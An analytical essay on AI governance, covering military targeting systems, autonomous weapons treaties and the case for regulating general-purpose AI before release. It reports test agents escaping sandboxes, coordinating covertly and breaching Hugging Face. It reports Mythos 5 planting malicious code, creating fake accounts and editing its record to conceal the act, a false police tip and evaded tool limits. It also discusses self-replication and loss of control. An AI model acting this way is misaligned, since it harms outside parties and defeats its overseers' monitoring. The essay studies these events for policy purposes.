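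Even the 90% figure is doubtful. One source said that the people who trained the system used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included some civil-defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted such mistakes as correct.

The army denied most of this. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is only a database for comparing intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently.

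The broad denial is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In a lecture at Tel Aviv University in early 2023, an officer who led AI work in Israeli signals intelligence described software that finds new suspects by comparing people with known Hamas members. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, that the army had adopted an unproven method that used AI on a vast scale to find targets. The newspaper also reported that on the first day of the war, the army allowed officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each of many strikes. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said it had stayed within the law.

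The error rate and the 20-second figure still rest on Abraham's sources. The number of deaths due to the software is also very hard to estimate, because commanders decided separately how many bystanders they were willing to kill. Under a limit of 20 civilians per strike, even an error-free list could have led to thousands of civilian deaths, which better testing of Lavender would not have prevented.

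### Drones that follow their targets

In Ukraine, a pilot usually steers a small attack drone through its camera. Radio jamming often cuts the connection during the final approach, so some drones now carry software that follows a target the pilot has marked on the screen and flies the last few hundred metres without the pilot's control. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

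A person still chooses the target in this arrangement, so a drone that searches for its own is a bigger step. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to find and select targets by itself, though this claim deserves some caution because it comes from Russia's enemy. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies have used drones that strike independently in some instances, but there has been no widespread rollout.

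There is little public evidence of particular civilians killed by such software, but drones with human pilots have killed many. United Nations monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon. Many of those pilots could see whom they were attacking, so human involvement does not guarantee restraint.

The STM Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone, was probably used in fighting in Libya in 2020, but a UN panel of experts did not establish that one attacked autonomously or killed anyone there. People often cite the case as the first attack on people by an autonomous weapon. The panel's March 2021 report said that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating soldiers, and that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer said that an operator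 must choose the target and approve the strike.

### Could machines start a war by accident?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash. Suppose two countries each have automated forces near a disputed border. One side's drone makes an ambiguous move, the other side's system treats it as an attack and fires, and the first side's system responds. Each program may do what its designers intended. Nobody can test the two together, because each country keeps its software secret. The exchange may be over before a commander understands how it began.

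War also lacks the safeguard that exchanges provided in markets, where they could pause trading and cancel some trades afterwards. No neutral party can stop the fighting between two armies while they check for errors, and a missile strike can't be undone.

The evidence for a flash war is mostly theoretical. In a 2020 war game run by RAND, an American research organisation, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but a single game with invented forces can only suggest what might happen. No known war has begun this way. Commanders also have good reasons to keep control over when a war starts, and the loss of a drone may provoke less anger than the death of a pilot. The danger seems greatest when a commander expects to lose by waiting, as with a missile attack, because handing the decision to a machine then looks most attractive.

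### Rules before a weapon is used

Governments already have some precautionary measures for narrow military systems. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a country that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but carries out similar reviews. Each country judges its own weapons, usually in secret, which weakens these reviews. Lawyers also disagree about whether a program like Lavender, which recommends targets but doesn't fire on them, counts as a weapon or a "means or method of warfare".

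The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before formal development starts and again before forces receive them. Developers must test them under realistic conditions, and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Few proposals for general-purpose AI would require approval this early.

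The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and its special approval requirement has large exceptions. A system that defends a base against missiles under human supervision doesn't need the approval, so Patriot would probably be exempt. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the approval in urgent cases. The directive's standard of "appropriate" judgment is vague, and Patriot's history gives some reason to worry about that. Hawley writes that air-defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. In his experience, officials would consider it met if someone was simply present at the console.

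### The campaign for a treaty

Campaigners want binding international rules before autonomous weapons become common. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict, and those designed to attack people. It would allow other autonomous weapons, with limits on their targets, duration and area of use. This precautionary proposal for narrow systems is based on what a system can do and whether anyone can undo the result. People make similar arguments about drug-design software that can propose toxic compounds.

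The United States has argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that more precise ones could spare civilians. If that is right, a ban could endanger civilians, since an army without self-guided drones may use artillery barrages instead. Campaigners for a ban answer that a machine can't make the legal judgments that war requires, such as whether a soldier is trying to surrender, and that nobody may be accountable when it gets one wrong.

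Countries have discussed the question since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which banned blinding lasers in 1995, before they were widely used. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement. Before a review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting formal negotiations.

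Efforts to secure negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons failed at a UN arms conference. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority at first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night this had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected both to negotiating and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold's publisher campaigns for a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

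The countries therefore have until 2028 to draft an instrument, but they haven't agreed whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" while conceding that it might also be seen as falling short. Campaigners could now look for another forum, as supporters of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines did. That would avoid the veto. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a ban on autonomous weapons without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build such weapons.

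### General-purpose models and the US-China talks

Armed forces also use general-purpose models now, mostly for tasks that support strikes. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military had used OpenAI's commercial models, through Microsoft, to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, which staff could then compare with the output of the military's own targeting systems. An Israeli officer said a translation program once confused an Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for "payment", and the person checking the translation missed the mistake at first. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build Thunderforge, a system that uses language models to help staff plan operations and compare options.

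Rules written for weapons are hard to apply to a model that translates messages or drafts a plan. The model doesn't select and attack anything, so Directive 3000.09 may not apply to it, yet a mistake could still put someone on a target list. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to set its own limits by refusing to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. It said that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, and it labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

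The United States and China have so far agreed only on a much more general principle. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, which the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December, the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

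The agreement's scope is also unclear. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an agreement about major military strikes, which would leave out most of what drones do in Ukraine, and notes that neither side has explained how it would work. In November 2024, the White House published a narrower understanding between President Biden and Xi that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's wording covers far more decisions, but "involved" is a weak requirement, since it also describes the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado and the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name.

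## Why would a general system need stricter treatment than a narrow one?

The same model can translate intercepted messages for an army, draft a battle plan and help a child with homework. That makes general-purpose AI harder to govern than a credit scorer or a missile battery, but the case for restricting it early needs more than that. Most versions of the argument run roughly like this:

1. A general system can do harm in many different uses.
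2. People can amplify its abilities after they have built it.
3. Many copies of it can fail in the same way.
4. Nobody could reverse some of the failures.
5. Therefore the last dependable point of control may come before the developer releases the system, or even before it trains one.

Narrow systems have some of these features too. Michigan's MiDAS software repeated one mistake thousands of times, and Patriot killed airmen, a harm no court could undo. But a faster computer would only have let MiDAS produce more findings of fraud. The second premise therefore matters most. If a general system kept exactly the abilities it had when its developer tested it, good tests might be enough, however broad the system was.

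The first and least controversial premise is that general-purpose AI is infrastructure shared by many sectors, as Xavier (2026) regards it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*. A bank supervisor can examine loans and a medical regulator can examine diagnoses, but one flaw in a model may affect both, along with many uses that no regulator watches. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, goes much further and treats general intelligence itself as the danger, since humans may be the only species whose way of surviving also threatens its survival. This argument rests on a single species, so it gives little idea of what any particular model will do.

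### From Good to Bostrom

People worried about amplification long before capable AI systems existed. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 view that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. An "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity, including machine design, could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and later writers call the process recursive self-improvement. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, not with a call for restraint, though he added the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

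Good's mechanism starts only once a machine is better than people at design. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) listed advantages that a program might have even if it were no cleverer than a person: it could run faster, use more memory, edit its own code and copy itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made a similar list in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) and stressed that although the first human-level AI may take a great deal of research, more can be made just by copying the software, so such systems could multiply until they filled the available hardware.

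In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how fast all this could happen and expressed the answer as a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If AI supplies much of the effort, optimisation power rises as the AI gets better. But recalcitrance may rise too, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Nobody can predict anything from the ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance without measuring both, which was not possible in 2014.

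### Copies and speed

How many copies could one developer run? Here is an illustrative calculation, with round numbers that don't describe any particular model or data centre.

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a model uses 10¹² parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. It needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so:

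- operations per token: 2 × 10¹²
- tokens per second, on a cluster that delivers 10²⁰ useful operations a second: 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 5 × 10⁷
- workers, if each produces ten tokens a second: 5 × 10⁷ ÷ 10 = 5 × 10⁶, or five million

Ten tokens a second is roughly 450 words of English a minute, about twice as fast as most adults read. A cluster of 100,000 chips could run millions of copies at that speed if each chip delivered 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Developers already pre-train leading models on clusters of about that size, so a company that has just finished training one may own enough hardware to run millions of copies the same week, far faster than any employer could hire and train that many people.

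The figure of five million depends on several assumptions. If the model writes ten tokens of private reasoning for each token of useful output, the cluster does the work of 500,000 workers. Chips also spend much of their time waiting for data when they generate text, so 10²⁰ useful operations may take several times as many chips as the makers' specifications suggest. But a model that uses only 10¹¹ parameters per token would give fifty million workers. All these figures assume that each copy can do the job.

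Five million workers also don't finish a project five million times sooner. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ n)

If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, even five million copies of an AI system can finish it at most ten times faster than one copy. If a hundredth does, the limit is a hundred times. Copies help most with jobs that split easily, such as searching a million files for security flaws.

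Greater speed helps with work that adding more copies can't shorten. Sotala calculates that a mind with a 10% speed advantage gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. Faster chips and better software can make a model faster without changing what it knows, and a developer can often run fewer copies at a higher speed.

None of this would make much difference to a narrow system. Five million copies of a credit formula could score every borrower in a country many times over, but they couldn't do any other work, whereas copies of a general model can do different jobs.

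### Gains after the first training

A developer can also make each copy more capable. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025, improvements in general-purpose AI have come increasingly from further training after the initial stage and from extra computation during use, and less from size alone.

Extra computation at the time of use lets a model work on a problem for longer before it answers. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, split the problem up and compare possible answers. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI used this approach to solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Working longer on each answer uses computing power that could have run other copies of the model, so a developer can't maximize both the number of copies and how carefully each one works.

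Further training can be cheap. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who obtained highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, and a DeepSeek model whose fine-tuning reportedly cost about $10,000, not counting the far larger cost of pre-training. Distillation helps others catch up, even when the teacher's developer keeps its model private. It doesn't advance the best models, because it needs a teacher that already has the ability.

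Developers add tools by writing software that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. With these tools, the model can work as an agent, which pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision. Researchers cited by Bengio and colleagues estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Better models and better tools each explain part of that growth.

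A test before release therefore shows only what a model can do at that time. A model might fail to plan a cyberattack in March and succeed in September because somebody has trained it further, connected it to better tools or let it think for ten times as long. This supports the second premise, but it is also a problem for anyone relying on a single decision before training. Xavier points out that rules tied only to the scale of training are likely to be incomplete, since so much improvement now comes later. A regulator would have to keep checking the model or leave a wide margin for later gains.

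### When AI does AI research

Good's idea was that machines would design better machines, and part of this now happens every day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware reports on a test in which each new Anthropic model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

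But writing code is only one part of research, so a lab can write much more code without making much more progress. The best public evidence on overall progress comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI.

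Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes an assessment's conclusion that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress in one year as in the previous two. METR's overall estimate is that the pace has doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were near 1.3 or 3.

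METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found that AI working entirely by itself can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

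There are several reasons to be careful with the estimate:

- Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports.
- If METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.
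- The benchmarks contain well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and Anthropic's best models are close to the maximum on more and more of them. Progress on messier work could be slower.
- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers.
- One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

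The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, but the evidence that it doubled is weaker, and readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. The result still surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

A doubling would also imply that AI speeds up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

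1. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training computation. If each supplied half of the earlier growth and computation grows no faster than before, then algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
2. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour. An acceleration of two to three times then requires four to nine times as much labour.
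3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that it is now about ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times, which fits. But the second step assumes that extra labour can always at least partly make up for a shortage of computers, which sceptics deny.

### Would the acceleration feed on itself?

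An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one come sooner, so a one-off doubling would be important but wouldn't qualify. Suppose that AI does all the research, that research speed doubles whenever the AI's ability doubles, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the next one arrives in 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, and the one after that in less than 7. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the next one needs 18 months and the one after that 27, so progress slows even though the same feedback exists.

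Better algorithms can make computers much faster at a task even without better hardware. Sotala mentions a standard planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. That was one well-studied problem, though, and nobody knows how much current AI methods can still improve.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the feedback as a chain in which better models supply more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces better models. He now thinks that better models supply much more labour than he had expected. His view of the rest of the chain changed only slightly, and he concludes that the evidence points towards accelerating progress but "could still go either way". Cotra is more alarmed. She says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence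 within a year if the acceleration compounds.

Anthropic's own warning threshold for this danger is progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

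### Copies that fail together

The third premise is that copies of one model make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a doctor with a 1% chance of misreading a certain kind of scan. If the doctors err independently, about ten hospitals get it wrong. If all 1,000 hospitals instead use one model that misreads that kind of scan, they all get it wrong. The model may still make fewer mistakes than the doctors over a year, but its mistakes come in clusters, and checking a scan with a second copy of the model helps very little.

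A hospital, the insurer that checks its bills and the lawyer who handles a complaint against it may all use the same general model. Because the copies they use share the same training, a trick that gets past one copy's safeguards will often get past the others', even though the copies receive different prompts and their answers usually include some randomness.

Sotala's deeper worry is that training could give a model a goal its developers didn't intend. Every copy would then have that goal, and copies that share a goal may cooperate better than people do. AI agents have already ignored restrictions on a small scale, but a few incidents don't show that millions of copies would work together against their owners.

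One large advantage of shared weights is that a developer that runs the model on its own computers can correct every copy at once, whereas nobody can retrain 1,000 doctors overnight. The third premise is therefore a good reason to regulate the developer as well as the hospitals. It's a weaker reason to act before release, unless the first failure could be very large or the developer could no longer correct the copies.

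### What nobody could take back

Developers lose control of the copies when they publish a model's weights, the file of parameters needed to run it. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model, that users can remove its safeguards more easily, and that they can run it without being monitored. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can warn people but can't withdraw the file. Theft of a private model's weights creates much the same problem.

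A model might also spread by itself. Sotala estimated in 2012 that a digital mind able to take over personal computers as well as the best malware authors of the day could run about 12,000 copies of itself. He assumed that each copy needs 10¹³ operations a second, close to the 2 × 10¹³ that each worker needs in the example above. However, a model with 10¹² parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per parameter. That is far more than a home computer's working memory, so the model would probably have to break into data centres.

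Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They judged in February 2026 that current systems couldn't yet cause this but were improving in relevant areas. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed pathogen would be irreversible in a simpler way, because switching off the model wouldn't undo the deaths. How much a government should give up to avoid a small chance of such an outcome depends partly on the expected loss.

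The conclusion therefore holds better when a developer plans to publish the weights, because the last dependable point of control then comes before release. A developer that offers the model through its own website can still add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model after release, which may be enough to control ordinary misuse.

Control before release can come too late if a developer uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research. This is already happening. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models. Customers and most regulators couldn't have seen that increase from public models alone.

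Even this doesn't show that developers should need government approval before each training run. They could pause training at intervals to test the model, and test it again before their own staff start using it. Approval before training makes most sense if those tests are unreliable, if a partly trained model could already escape or be worth stealing, or if a company under competitive pressure wouldn't halt a run it had already spent money on.

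### Could narrow services do the same?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University, argued for picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than one general machine that improves itself. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded time and resources, and together they could give people the same abilities. A company seeking a new drug, for instance, could use one service to read the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan the trials. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI could improve AI without any single system that rewrites itself or has long-term goals of its own.

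This is a serious objection. It suggests that engineers can avoid the most frightening failures, because they can get the benefits of broad ability without building an agent that might resist control. It also suggests that a law aimed at general models could miss the danger, since someone could assemble the same ability from parts that each count as narrow.

METR's findings support part of Drexler's account. Anthropic's progress seems to have roughly doubled while AI still couldn't do the most important research alone. People direct the AI, and it helps them with many separate tasks, which looks more like Drexler's services than Good's machine. But this also means that progress can accelerate without an autonomous agent, so Drexler's account is less reassuring than it first appears.

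Building a system from separate parts doesn't guarantee safety either, since the harm in the flash crash came from how separate programs interacted. If a collection of services can do nearly everything, someone has to test them together.

Developers have also mostly chosen differently since 2019. They usually build one broad model and adapt it to many jobs, so services with different names may share the same weights and flaws. Customers often prefer an agent that can finish a job to a set of services they have to coordinate themselves. Drexler could fairly reply that this is a commercial choice and that governments could push companies towards services with strict limits on what each may do and for how long. His objection is therefore more persuasive as advice on how to build AI than as a reason to treat today's general models like credit scorers. It does suggest that lawmakers should consider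 what a system can do, however its makers built it.

### Bottlenecks between ability and power

Another objection is that even if models become very capable, this won't quickly give anyone much power, because ideas need experiments, products need factories and customers, and plans need other people's permission. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broad version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*.

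Computing power is probably the scarce resource in AI research. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) argues that a faster team can write and debug its experiments in hours instead of days, but still has to wait for cluster time, power and clean data. Faster labour then mostly lengthens the queue for the machines. Amdahl's law also applies here. If experiments take a tenth of the time and nobody can shorten them, research can go at most ten times as fast.

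Davidson thinks METR's result counts against only the most extreme version of this objection, in which extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation. The result doesn't rule out a milder version, in which computing power limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work only at scales nobody has reached, so researchers couldn't discover them until larger clusters were built.

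Outside the laboratory, the strength of the bottlenecks depends on the task. A terrorist with good instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials and practical skill, and Bengio and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much these barriers still hold people back. Cyberattacks need much less of either, and code that exploits a vulnerability can travel over the internet in seconds. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same tools, but they have to test a fix and install it on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine the defenders missed. An AI system could also hire people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it, which would weaken some of the barriers that limit what software can do alone.

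If the bottlenecks hold for years, governments will have time to notice failures and correct them, and the case for approval before training becomes much weaker. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident about this. Outsiders can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several bottlenecks.

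## What have general-purpose systems done so far that bears on the case?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested by developers and a government institute broke into companies' computers and tried to deceive real people, though nobody had told them to. Three well-documented episodes did little damage, but they are some of the best evidence so far on whether general-purpose systems need early restrictions, and people draw nearly opposite lessons from them.

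### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the test, ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI ran the test to learn what its models could do, and used weaker safeguards than its customers get. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

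The agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and searched other companies' systems for solutions. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they also got into an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into accounts on four other services. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 actions in four and a half days. Rescana, a security company, reports no evidence that the agents tampered with public models or datasets.

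The attack didn't improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already got the correct flag by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face in search of a proper solution because they had read about a version of the test that also checks how an agent found the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Much of what happened seems to be because the agents had tasks that may have been impossible and a great deal of computing power to use on each.

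Some agents read the messages, wrote that the activity was unethical and refused to join in. Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system until a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. This is mixed evidence for the worry that copies of one model will fail together, because the agents pooled their discoveries and adopted each other's goals but didn't all make the same choice.

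OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing before they breached Hugging Face. An agent left the first message on 12 May, during training, and staff saw messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July an outage led OpenAI to rebuild the affected service. This accidentally deleted the messages, but the people in charge didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out about two and a half days later, on 13 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the breach the next day, about eight weeks after the first signs.

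OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it hadn't used it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful outputs, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

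### The British test of Mythos 5

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had a similar problem that month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models had to solve a security challenge, such as retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking to measure the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those ten runs involved its model Claude Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs with that model.

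In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the agents had been acting against real targets since 25 July. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the test.

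The agent had called the people it was attacking "personas", so perhaps it mistook them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation. The researchers took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

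Simple ignorance is therefore a poor explanation. The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found in its answers supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. But the explicit prohibition stopped 22 of 25 attacks, and AISI's original instructions hadn't prohibited deceiving people or using the internet for purposes other than the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, but this can't be the whole explanation either, since the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

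Järviniemi and colleagues measured how common the behaviour is by running eight models through 100 simulated security challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were 7% and 8%, and the other four models were at 1% or lower. Anthropic's newer models do much better on this test than Mythos 5, but they also much more often raise the possibility that their behaviour is being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

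AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes similar rules for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several milder cases. Claude models had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal and informed the agencies and the White House.

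Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely claiming it might have information about a case, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went to spam. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable.

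*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This should prevent a repeat during tests, but it also makes the tests less like the work customers give Claude.

Anthropic had also been slow to discover more serious cases. In July it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could conceivably have reached the internet, and found three, the earliest from April, in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. None of the organisations had noticed before Anthropic told them, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth case in a much larger search, but no others as serious. Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, compared with one in five when AISI gave Mythos 5 a hard task and an open connection. These rates differ so much that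 neither is a good estimate of the general risk.

### How models behave outside such tests

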